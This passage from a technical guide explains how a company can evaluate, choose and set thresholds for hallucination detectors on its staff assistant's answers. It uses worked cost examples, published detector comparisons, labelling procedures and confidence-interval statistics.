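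The detector therefore affects the decision only when the cut-off lies between the risk in passed answers and the risk in flagged ones. At the vendor's rates, this means a miss has to be between about 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a false alarm. At the worse rates, the range narrows to about 8.6 to 32 times.

### When to review everything, narrow the service or not launch

If even the answers the detector passes are too risky, the company can have a person check every answer before the employee sees it. At three minutes each, 10,000 answers a day would take 500 hours, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. Checking only the answers about notice periods might be affordable, since 200 of them a day, for example, would take ten hours.

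If the company can't find the reviewers, it should have the assistant refer questions about notice periods to the personnel department. The company would then need a way to recognise these questions, and any it missed would still get an unchecked answer.

Sometimes the service isn't worth launching. Suppose a wrong answer costs €60 on average across all subjects, and each correct answer saves €1.50 of an employee's time. The 9,500 correct answers then save €14,250 a day. The €3 cost of a false alarm already includes the lost saving.

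| | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | €0 | €30,000 | −€15,750 |
| Detector at the vendor's rates | €2,850 | €6,000 | +€5,400 |
| Detector at the worse local rates | €7,125 | €13,500 | −€6,375 |

The company should launch the assistant with the detector if the vendor's rates hold. At the worse rates, the detector still saves money, but the assistant loses more than it earns, so the company should either not launch it or limit it to subjects where errors cost less.

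### The same balanced accuracy, different flags

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) studied what happens when people rely on imperfect detectors of unsupported claims. They tested five detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have judged whether a document supports a claim, usually a single sentence. They split one of the 11, RAGTruth, into its four sources, making 14 datasets in all. Two of the detectors were OpenAI models acting as judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were MiniCheck models, smaller models trained to check claims against documents.

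The two best detectors looked interchangeable in average balanced accuracy, with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B at 77.4% and GPT-4 Turbo at 76.2%. Counting RAGTruth as four datasets instead of one reverses their order, with GPT-4 Turbo at 76.9% and Bespoke-MiniCheck at 76.7%.

But the two detectors often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims at least one detector flagged, both flagged fewer than half on five of the 14 datasets and fewer than 65% on nine. The overlap was smaller on datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported, as would be the case in the staff assistant. Reviewers would therefore see different problems depending on which detector they used.

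On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to experts' questions, the two detectors also made opposite trade-offs.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 32% | 61% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 67% | 47% | 60% |

If these rates applied to the company's 10,000 answers, Bespoke-MiniCheck would catch about 70 more hallucinated answers than GPT-4 Turbo and raise about 1,450 more false alarms, or roughly 21 extra false alarms for each extra hallucinated answer caught. By the cost rule, Bespoke-MiniCheck is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about 21 times as much as a false alarm.

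### Misjudged error rates and rankings

Godbole and Jia also compared the share of claims that each detector flagged with the share that people judged unsupported. The largest gaps on TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, were for one summarisation system.

| Who judged the system | Unsupported claims | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
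| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

For whole summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate is 29.8 points too low and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's is 29.8 points too high, although both detectors have a balanced accuracy of about 69% on this dataset. The gap grows because a single flagged claim makes the whole summary count as wrong. If a detector independently has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each correct claim, it will flag 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of summaries that contain four claims, all of them correct.

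Some gaps on other datasets are larger. In RAGTruth, people found unsupported claims in 5.8% of GPT-4's descriptions of businesses. MiniCheck-FlanT5 flagged 72.3% of the same descriptions, and GPT-4 Turbo flagged 2.6%. A team that trusted MiniCheck-FlanT5 might abandon a good system, and a team that trusted GPT-4 Turbo would underestimate the system's error rate by more than half. The same detector can also err in different directions. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate of every system on TofuEval-MediaSum but overestimated it for all six systems on RAGTruth's everyday questions.

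These gaps would matter less if detectors ranked systems correctly. Godbole and Jia tested whether detectors found statistically significant differences between the same pairs of systems as people did, using eight datasets with output from six systems each. On average, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people on 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20%.

In nearly all of these mistakes, the detector either found a difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they showed. The paper reports that no detector reversed a significant difference, although one of its tables shows a single reversal by MiniCheck-RoBERTa. False differences can still be misleading. On TofuEval-MediaSum, people judged nearly equal shares of two systems' claims to be unsupported, 19.2% and 20.4%. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% and 12.7%, which made the first system seem to make about half as many errors. With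 only six systems per dataset, the exact percentages are uncertain.

Two kinds of detector error could also cause trouble for the staff assistant. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the source. For example, they could miss an answer that repeats a handbook sentence but changes €150 to €180. The detectors also wrongly flagged correct claims more often when the wording differed from the source.

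Splitting long documents into pieces can also raise a detector's false alarm rate. When Godbole and Jia split documents into pieces of about 500 tokens for Bespoke-MiniCheck, its false alarm rate on WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, rose from 16% to 36%, while its recall rose only from 86% to 90%.

The human labels contain mistakes too. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit by Seo and colleagues, who found that 9.1% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. These problems could explain some of the disagreement between detectors and people, but hardly the difference between 5.8% and 72.3%.

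### What has changed since that study

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page says the company shut down the study's better OpenAI judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the tested version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Teams can still run the MiniCheck models, which are openly available, but newer detectors have overtaken them. Hobbs and Hinson report that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. The leader, nimble-v4-max, comes from Bespoke Labs, which also published Bespoke-MiniCheck.

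Its average balanced accuracy is 79.5%, only about two points above the best detector in Godbole and Jia's study, though the two figures come from different parts of the benchmark. There is no visible progress on ExpertQA, where the six leading systems score between 59.0% and 60.6%, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck did.

Hobbs and Hinson also measured two commercial decision models on 29,320 claims. Each caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones. If these rates held for the company's answers, the detector would catch 335 of the 500 hallucinated answers, its precision would be 24%, and 1.9% of passed answers would be wrong. These results are closer to the vendor's column in the traffic table than to the worse one, but the rates come from a benchmark, not the company's documents.

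Their own product, GauntletScore, uses those two models and a general-purpose frontier model, and it counts evidence against a claim only when two of the three agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, this rule reduced false alarms by 2.7 points compared with the frontier model alone, but also reduced recall by 2.0 points. The difference in balanced accuracy was not significant. The company might prefer the combination for blocking answers and the frontier model alone for choosing which answers a reviewer sees.

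### Medical notes, court filings and a government assistant

Abridge sells software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* explains how the company uses a detector in a setting where errors can harm patients. The process has three steps:

1. A language model trained on more than 50,000 examples checks each claim in the draft against the conversation and the patient's record, and writes out its reasons.
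2. A second system receives each claim that the detector considers unsupported. It corrects the claim, deletes it or treats the flag as a false alarm.
3. The clinician who saw the patient reviews the whole note, including the parts that the detector passed, before it enters the record.

In one example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, the detector flags it, and the second system changes it to Lexapro. Abridge doesn't use the detector to decide whether a note is safe to file. It acknowledges that "No guardrail is perfect" and has clinicians review every note, which follows the cost rule for cases where a miss is very harmful.

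Abridge also grades unsupported claims by severity. A wrong dose could cause serious harm, while mentioning diabetes when the conversation covered only a diabetes drug may be a reasonable inference. A team that grades errors this way can give each grade its own penalty in the rule.

The company reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, but it doesn't report a false alarm rate. The test set includes artificial errors, so recall on natural errors may be lower, as with HaluEval.

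The missing false alarm rate matters because hallucinations in clinical notes can be rare. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of those serious enough to affect a diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if a detector had 97% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, only about 13% of the sentences it flagged would contain hallucinations. Claim-by-claim checks also miss omissions, which the study found at a rate of 3.45%, more than twice the hallucination rate.

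Hobbs and Hinson report that in September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule for lawyers. A person would have to check the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI, even if an automated checker had passed it.

GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions from the UK government's website, is an example of a delayed launch. The decisions were about the assistant, not a detector, but the company faces the same choice. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes three internal test phases, a trial with a dozen users and then a pilot with 1,000 invited users. Experts assessed the answers and the pages the system had retrieved.

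Nearly 70% of users in the late 2023 test of GOV.UK Chat found the answers useful, but the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website. The Government Digital Service made changes and aimed the next pilot at people who run a business (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). It decided to offer the assistant to everyone who uses the GOV.UK app only after two public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

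### Whether a visible check makes people less careful

If employees know that a detector checks every answer, they may read the unflagged ones less carefully. Suppose that without a detector they notice 60% of the 500 hallucinated answers and act on the other 200. At the worse local rates, the detector misses 225 hallucinated answers. If employees trust all of these, they act on 25 more wrong answers than they would without the detector. At the vendor's rates, they would act on at most 100 wrong answers, so the detector would help even if they stopped checking the unflagged ones.

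Experiments on related features give some reason to worry. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such assistants, describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong ones. In another study it covers, three interventions reduced excessive trust in some set-ups but generally didn't help people tell when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after making a poor decision.

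Warnings about specific problems can help users. In the user study *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI (2025)*, people who saw warnings tailored to the answer did better than those who saw a standard warning or none. They answered 89% of questions correctly when the model's output had a low level of hallucination and 81% when it had a high level. But they also trusted the model 0.67 points more on a five-point scale than the other groups did, which could be harmful if the detector misses an error and no warning appears.

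General warnings are easy to overlook. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the first versions warned about inaccurate answers on the start page and later on a separate page, but neither warning was effective enough. The team moved the warnings into the chat itself. CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots* reports that some users underestimated or ignored the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Employees might trust an assistant that carries their company's name for the same reason.

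None of these results measures how people treat an answer that a detector has wrongly passed, so the size of the effect in the staff assistant is unknown. The company can reduce the risk by not marking passed answers as "checked" or "verified". It can instead show the handbook passage next to every answer, so employees can compare the two in a few seconds.

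## How to test candidate detectors on your own data

The company's shortlist contains an entailment model, a strong LLM judge and two cheaper judges, pplx and JEV. Nobody knows their error rates on the staff assistant's answers, so the team needs a local test set, which is a sample of those answers labelled by people. Running the detectors is quick. Most of the work is choosing and labelling the answers, then calculating how much the team can conclude from the results. The company's figures below are invented, as before.

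### Decide what counts before seeing any results

The team starts with a labelling guide that defines hallucination and covers awkward cases. An answer is hallucinated if it makes any claim that the retrieved passages don't support. The Oktoberfest remark counts as hallucinated, but the labeller marks it as harmless. A refusal counts as correct. An answer that leaves out a condition or repeats an outdated page isn't hallucinated by this definition, but the labeller notes that it could mislead an employee.

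Next, the team writes down the intended use, which here is to block flagged answers and show the relevant handbook page instead. It also decides what result would be good enough. With the costs assumed earlier, the assistant saves €14,250 a day on correct answers. Blocking all 9,500 correct answers would cost €28,500, and missing all 500 hallucinated ones would cost €30,000. The service therefore pays for itself if

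€28,500 × false alarm rate + €30,000 × (1 − recall) < €14,250

The team requires this to hold even if both error rates are at the high end of their margins of error. It also requires a recall of at least 60% on any risky topic that it tests separately. If it set these limits after seeing the results, it could easily choose ones that its favourite detector happened to meet.

### Which answers to sample

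The team should draw the answers at random from several typical weeks of the assistant's log. Complaints are a poor substitute because employees report only the errors they notice. The team also needs to save the passages the assistant received for each answer, since the handbook may change before anyone labels the answers. It should also remove names and health details from the questions.

If thirty employees asked the same question and received the same wrong deadline, those thirty answers provide little more evidence than one. The team should keep only one or two of them in the sample and note how common the question is.

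A random sample contains few answers on rare topics, even if errors on them are serious. Suppose the log holds 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 are about parental leave. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, so the team adds another 200. The team then has to weight the results, because parental leave makes up about 18% of the labelled answers but only 2% of the log.

| | Other topics | Parental leave |
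|---|---|---|
| Answers in the log | 98,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers labelled | 980 | 220 |
| Logged answers that each one represents | 100 | 9.1 |
| Hallucinated | 47 | 33 |
| Hallucinated and flagged by the detector | 38 | 16 |

Adding the columns without weights gives a recall of 54/80 = 68%. With the weights, the log contains an estimated 4,700 + 300 = 5,000 hallucinated answers, of which the detector would flag about 3,800 + 145 = 3,945, a recall of 79%. Weighting also lowers the estimated hallucination rate from 6.7% to 5.0%. The extra answers hardly affect the overall result, but they show that the detector catches only about half of the hallucinations on parental leave.

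An extra sample can be based on word overlap with the source as well as on topic. Godbole and Jia recommend choosing examples with different amounts of overlap, because detectors often miss small errors in text that is otherwise copied. For the staff assistant, the team could add answers that repeat most of a handbook sentence and contain a number or a date.

### Labels from people who haven't seen the scores

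At least two people who know the company's rules should label each answer independently. They should see the question, the passages and the answer, but not any detector's score or verdict.

Showing annotators suggested labels to save time can bias the labels they choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who marked themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, that share rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1 against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels were the same.

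Workers were also slower with the suggestions, taking 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain some of the difference. Themes are open to interpretation, so suggestions probably influence labels less when an expert compares a deadline with a handbook page. But if both labellers saw the same detector's verdicts, their labels would favour that detector. The labellers would also agree with each other more often, so high agreement wouldn't reveal the problem.

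A model can still help once people have given their own labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what texts reveal about their speakers and saw a model's output only after their first judgment. The model had found some examples they had missed, and an expert settled the disagreements. If the company does this, it should also recheck some answers where the model and the labellers agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

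### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

Suppose two labellers each mark 20 of the first 200 answers as hallucinated, and 14 of those are the same. They disagree about 12 answers and agree about 188, or 94%. This figure overstates how well they agree on which answers are hallucinated, because most answers are plainly correct. Even if they had marked no answers in common, they would still have agreed on 80%.

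Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller marks 10% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.67. If they had marked no answers in common, kappa would have been −0.11.

The labellers then discuss the 12 disputed answers with a third person, who decides the final labels before anyone looks at the detector results. If a dispute comes from an unclear rule, the team should correct the guide and recheck any earlier labels the change affects. Some answers will remain ambiguous, so the team can calculate the results twice, counting those answers first as hallucinated and then as correct. If this changes which detector the team would choose, the team needs to refine its definition of hallucination before relying on the test.

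Labels for the type of error are usually less reliable than yes-or-no labels for whether there is an error. In *Refusing the Impossible*, the LLM judge and the human annotators agreed on the type of hallucination for only 67% of the responses that both labeled as hallucinated. They agreed much more often on the outcome itself. The company should therefore treat figures for separate types of error as rough.

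### Run every candidate on the same answers

Each candidate detector receives the same answers and passages. The team records the model version, instructions and threshold, and saves every score and verdict, along with the cost and time taken.

The test should also include some trivial detectors. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length rivalled real detectors, and Dubanowska and colleagues found that a rule based only on the task came close to them on RAGTruth. The company can rank its answers by length and choose a cut-off that gives the same false alarm rate as the candidate. If the candidate's recall isn't clearly higher than the recall from length alone, the candidate isn't worth paying for.

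The team should report recall and false alarm rates separately for each type of request and each topic, and give the counts behind every percentage. A rate of 67% could come from 200 of 300 cases or from two of three, which is almost no evidence.

The team should also hold out one whole topic to test how well the judge works on topics it wasn't adjusted for. Even a judge that needs no training has instructions and a threshold, and the team will adjust both to the examples it sees. Suppose the team sets aside the IT questions, adjusts the judge on the other topics, and then tests it on 200 IT answers. The judge flags 38 of the 190 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 20%, compared with 9% on the other topics. The ten hallucinated IT answers are too few to estimate recall well, so the false alarm rate is the more useful warning. The team can add IT examples and readjust the judge, but it should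 expect similar trouble whenever the assistant starts answering questions on a new subject.

### How many answers are enough

The company wants to know how a detector will do on future answers, but the labelled answers are only a sample. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A confidence interval shows how far apart the two might plausibly be.

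Recall depends only on the hallucinated answers, so a large sample can still give an imprecise estimate of it. If 10% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 hallucinations. A detector that catches 16 of them has a recall of 80%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 92%, so it could be catching little more than half of hallucinations or nearly all of them. If it also flags 18 of the 180 correct answers, its false alarm rate is 10%, with a narrower interval of 6% to 15%.

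These are Wilson intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends them for yes-or-no results on small samples. If a detector catches a share p of n hallucinations, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, a popular method that resamples the same data many times, when there are fewer than 100 items. In his simulations, they were too narrow in almost every setting.

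The next table shows how slowly the interval shrinks for a detector that catches 80% of the hallucinations.

| Hallucinated answers in the sample | 95% interval for recall | Random answers needed at a 10% base rate | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

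Some uses need strong evidence that misses are very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 5% of hallucinations, a team needs to see it catch 59 out of 59. A detector that missed exactly 5% would have a 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8% chance of doing that. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, the team would have to check about 1,180 random answers, on average, to find 59. If the detector misses one, the team needs 93 hallucinations, or about 1,860 answers.

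A good detector can easily fail this test. Even one that misses only 1% of hallucinations has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. Given the recall figures in published comparisons, the company's candidates are unlikely to come close to that miss rate, so the test would mostly confirm that they can't guarantee safety on their own.

### Comparing two detectors

The team first tests its candidates on a development sample of 1,000 random answers, 50 of them hallucinated. An LLM judge catches 40 of the hallucinations and the entailment model catches 34. The intervals for their detection rates, 67–89% and 54–79%, overlap, but this doesn't settle which detector is better. Because the team ran both on the same answers, the useful evidence is in the hallucinations that only one of them caught.

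| | Entailment model catches it | Entailment model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge catches it | 30 | 10 |
| Judge misses it | 4 | 6 |

The 36 answers on which both detectors succeeded or both failed don't favour either one. Of the other 14, the judge got ten right and the other detector got four. If the two were equally good, each of these 14 would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 4. In the "mid-p" version that Arawjo recommends, that probability is 12%, so the judge's lead of 12 percentage points could easily be luck.

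If the judge alone had caught seven hallucinations and the entailment model alone had caught one, their recall could still have been 80% and 68%, with only the overlap between their catches changed. But the probability would have been 4%, which is fairly good evidence that the judge is better.

The team has to repeat the test on the 950 correct answers to compare false alarms. If the judge has better recall but more false alarms, statistical tests can't determine which detector is better, and the team has to use its cost rule to weigh missed hallucinations against false alarms.

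Six detectors, including the baselines, make 15 pairs to compare. If all six were equally good and the tests were independent, the team would still have a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The team therefore needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, does this automatically.

### Why the winner's score is too high

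The detector that scores highest in a comparison may have won partly because the sample happened to suit it, so its score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose six detectors all have a true recall of 70% and make independent errors. If a team tests them on 20 hallucinations, the best score will average about 82%. With 100 hallucinations, it will average about 76%. If the detectors miss many of the same hallucinations, their scores will differ less and the highest will be less inflated.

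Every variation of a detector counts as another candidate. A team that tests six detectors with every combination of five sets of instructions and ten thresholds has tested 300 candidates, any of which could score well by chance.

The remedy is to set aside a final sample that nobody uses to choose or adjust a detector. The team picks its detector on the development sample, locks the version, instructions and threshold, and then runs it once on the final sample. It bases its decision only on that result. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the examples used to adjust a judge from those used to check it.

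If the chosen detector fails, the team needs new labelled answers to test the runner-up. Trying detectors on the same final sample until one passes would use that sample to choose the detector as well as to test it.

### When labelling seems too expensive

The plan so far requires 2,200 labelled answers: 1,000 for development, 1,000 for the final sample and 200 extra about parental leave. If two people label every answer and each takes three minutes per answer, the labelling takes 220 hours in total and costs €8,800 at €40 an hour.

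The cost of this test is easy for the company to justify. If the detector turned out to have the worse error rates from the earlier example, the company would lose €6,375 a day, and the test costs less than a day and a half of that loss. A service with 50 answers a day would lose only about €32 a day at the same error rates, and a person could check every answer in two and a half hours. A service that small needs a cheaper test or no detector at all.

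The simplest way to reduce the labelling work is to have the second person label only part of the sample. That part should include every answer the first person marked as hallucinated, mixed with at least as many others so the second person can't guess the first label. This will remove most of the wrongly marked answers from the small hallucinated group, but it will find few of the hallucinations the first person missed.

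**Letting an LLM label everything** saves the most time, but labeling errors can ruin the result. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA and found that they agreed on 95.3%. GPT-5-mini missed 0.46% of the wrong answers, but it marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, often because they were hedged or incomplete.

At a 5% base rate, those error rates would make a detector's recall look much lower than it is. Among 10,000 answers, the LLM would label 498 real hallucinations and about 808 correct answers as hallucinated. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag about 398 of the 498 and 81 of the 808, assuming its errors are unrelated to the LLM's. Its measured recall would be 479/1,306 = 37%.

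LLM labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by missing errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether LLMs could find the faulty items in a grammar benchmark, which made up 5.5% of the total. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of all items but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, while a single person found 47%. A team can't tell from high agreement alone which way its labels are wrong.

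**Correcting LLM labels with human ones.** A team can have an LLM label every answer and people label a random sample of them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that a small set of human labels alone gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of LLM labels alone gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

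Suppose the LLM marks 6% of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, and people label a random 200 of them. The people mark 6% of the 200 as hallucinated, but the LLM marks 7%, so the LLM's rate is one percentage point too high. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 6% − 1% = 5%. The human labels alone would have given 6%, but the LLM marked a larger share of the 200 than of all 1,000, which suggests that the 200 contained slightly more hallucinations than usual.

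The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the LLM's labels and the human ones. With n human labels among N answers, each human label is worth about

1 ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels in a test without an LLM. If ρ² is 0.4, the 200 labels in the example do the work of about 290. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile from about that level and advises against using the LLM at all if ρ² is below 0.2. The GPT-5-mini labels would have a ρ² of only about 0.35 at a 5% base rate, even though they would still match the human labels on 92% of answers.

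The method also requires people to label a random sample of the answers, not the ones that look interesting or easy. At a 5% base rate, 200 answers contain only about ten hallucinations, so even the equivalent of 50% more labels leaves little evidence about recall. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate how many human labels a team needs for a given precision. It accepts LLM ratings as a full replacement for human labels only where the stakes are low and the concept is well defined.

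**Labelling the answers that a detector flags.** Hallucinations are more common among flagged answers, so labelling those answers finds them faster. In the earlier example of a day with 10,000 answers, a detector with the vendor's rates flags 1,350 and passes 8,650. If people label 300 answers from each group, they will find about 89 hallucinations among the flagged answers and three or four among the passed ones. A random sample of 600 answers would contain about 30.

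This gives a good estimate of precision, but recall now depends on those three or four. Each one represents about 29 passed answers. If the labellers happen to find two, the estimated recall is 87%, and if they find six, it is 70%. A team that skips the passed answers will find no misses, so its detector will appear to have perfect recall. If it labels only what several candidates flagged, it will overlook the hallucinations that all of them missed.

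**Correcting the detector's count.** A team that only wants the hallucination rate can calculate it from the share of flagged answers:

hallucination rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

With the vendor's rates, this gives (13.5% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 5%, which is correct. But the formula fails badly if the detector's error rates are estimated from too few hallucinations. Godbole and Jia estimated them from the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hallucinated least of the systems in RAGTruth, and applied them to the other systems. On one set of news summaries, the average error in the estimated hallucination rates was 4.5 percentage points without the correction and 65.6 points with it.

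### The acceptance record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance on generative AI in 2024 that covers tests like this one. To address confabulation, its word for hallucination, it suggests that organisations measure or estimate the errors in their metrics before deployment and demonstrate "construct validity", meaning that a metric measures the intended concept. It also suggests documenting the annotators' instructions and having people who didn't help develop a system assess it.

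Recall and a false alarm rate, reported with intervals, describe a detector's errors, but they don't establish construct validity, which is whether the detector's target matches what the company cares about. The company cares about answers that mislead employees, but it has defined hallucination as a lack of support in the passages. It can compare the two using the labellers' notes. Suppose that 12 of the 50 hallucinated answers in the final sample are harmless additions, while 15 of the 950 supported answers are misleading because they omit a condition or repeat an outdated rule. Even a perfect hallucination detector would then catch only 38 of the 53 misleading answers, or 72%.

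NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a more general method, with four stages for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

The company's record fits on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | LLM judge; version, instructions and threshold fixed before the final test |
| Scope | GPT-6 Astra's answers in English, based on the current handbook, travel policy and IT guides; the personnel department handles notice periods |
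| Use | block flagged answers and show the relevant page |
| Error that counts | any claim that the retrieved passages don't support |
| Labels | two people from the personnel department, without detector scores; kappa 0.67 on the first 200; a third person settled disputes |
| Final random sample | 1,000 answers, 50 hallucinated: 5.0% (95% interval 3.8–6.5%) |
| Recall | 40/50 = 80% (67–89%) |
| False alarm rate | 105/950 = 11% (9–13%) |
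| Passed answers that are wrong | 10/855 = 1.2% (0.6–2.1%) |
| Recall of answer length at the same false alarm rate | 14/50 = 28% (17–42%) |
| Parental leave, separate sample | recall 16/33 = 48% (33–65%) |
| Transfer test | false alarm rate of 20% on IT questions before adjustment, 9% on other topics |
| Known gap | 15 supported but misleading answers per 1,000 |
| Expected daily result | +€5,100; about +€570 with both error rates at the bad end of their intervals |
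| Decision | accept within this scope, except for parental leave |

The daily result is positive even when both error rates are at the worst ends of their intervals, so the detector narrowly meets the main requirement. But the calculation assumes that exactly 5% of answers are hallucinated. If the true rate were 6.5% and both error rates were at their worst, the service would lose about €2,600 a day. All three rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, but the possible loss is a reason for the company to start with a few departments.

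Parental leave fails the 60% requirement, so questions about it will go to the personnel department, along with those about notice periods. Excluding the 20 parental-leave answers from the random sample raises recall only from 80% to 81%.

The team wrote the grounds for rejection into the record before it opened the final sample:

- The service would lose money with recall and the false alarm rate at the bad ends of their intervals.
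- Answer length does about as well as the detector at the same false alarm rate.
- Counting the ambiguous answers differently would reverse the decision.
- Somebody used the final sample to choose or adjust the detector.

The acceptance covers only the versions of the assistant and judge that you tested, and the languages and subjects in your sample.

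## How to set the threshold and keep checking after launch

The company accepted its LLM judge with a threshold that the team had chosen using the development sample and fixed before the final test. The threshold will keep working only while new answers resemble the ones in that sample.

### Choosing a threshold on one sample and confirming it on another

The judge gives each answer a risk score from 0 to 1. For each possible threshold, the team counts the hallucinations caught and the correct answers flagged among the 1,000 development answers. It then adds up the costs assumed earlier, €3 for a false alarm and €60 for a miss.

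| Threshold | Hallucinations caught (of 50) | Correct answers flagged (of 950) | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 19 | €1,437 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 48 | €1,104 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 95 | €885 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 228 | €1,104 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 475 | €1,605 |

A threshold of 0.5 has the lowest expected cost. Under the cost rule, blocking an answer reduces expected cost if the chance that it is hallucinated is above 4.8%. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 flags 53 more answers, of which 6 (11%) are hallucinated. Lowering it further to 0.3 flags another 136, of which only 3 (2.2%) are hallucinated, so that step costs more than it saves. Neighbouring thresholds differ by only a few hallucinations, so the team gains nothing by comparing 0.47 with 0.48.

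The €885 figure is probably slightly too low, because the team chose the threshold with the lowest measured cost. On the final sample, errors at the same threshold cost €915. Chance could easily explain such a small rise, so the team keeps the threshold at 0.5.

### Conformal calibration, step by step

Some teams need a firm limit on one error more than the lowest total cost. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from labelled examples so that one error rate stays below a chosen limit. It works with any detector that returns a score. To limit false alarms to a rate α, a team takes four steps:

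1. Collect n answers that people have labelled correct, and score them with the detector.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new answer that scores above it.

Suppose a team has nine correct answers and accepts a false alarm rate of 20%. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold's position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score. A new correct answer adds a tenth score, which is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. The detector flags the new answer only if its score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10.

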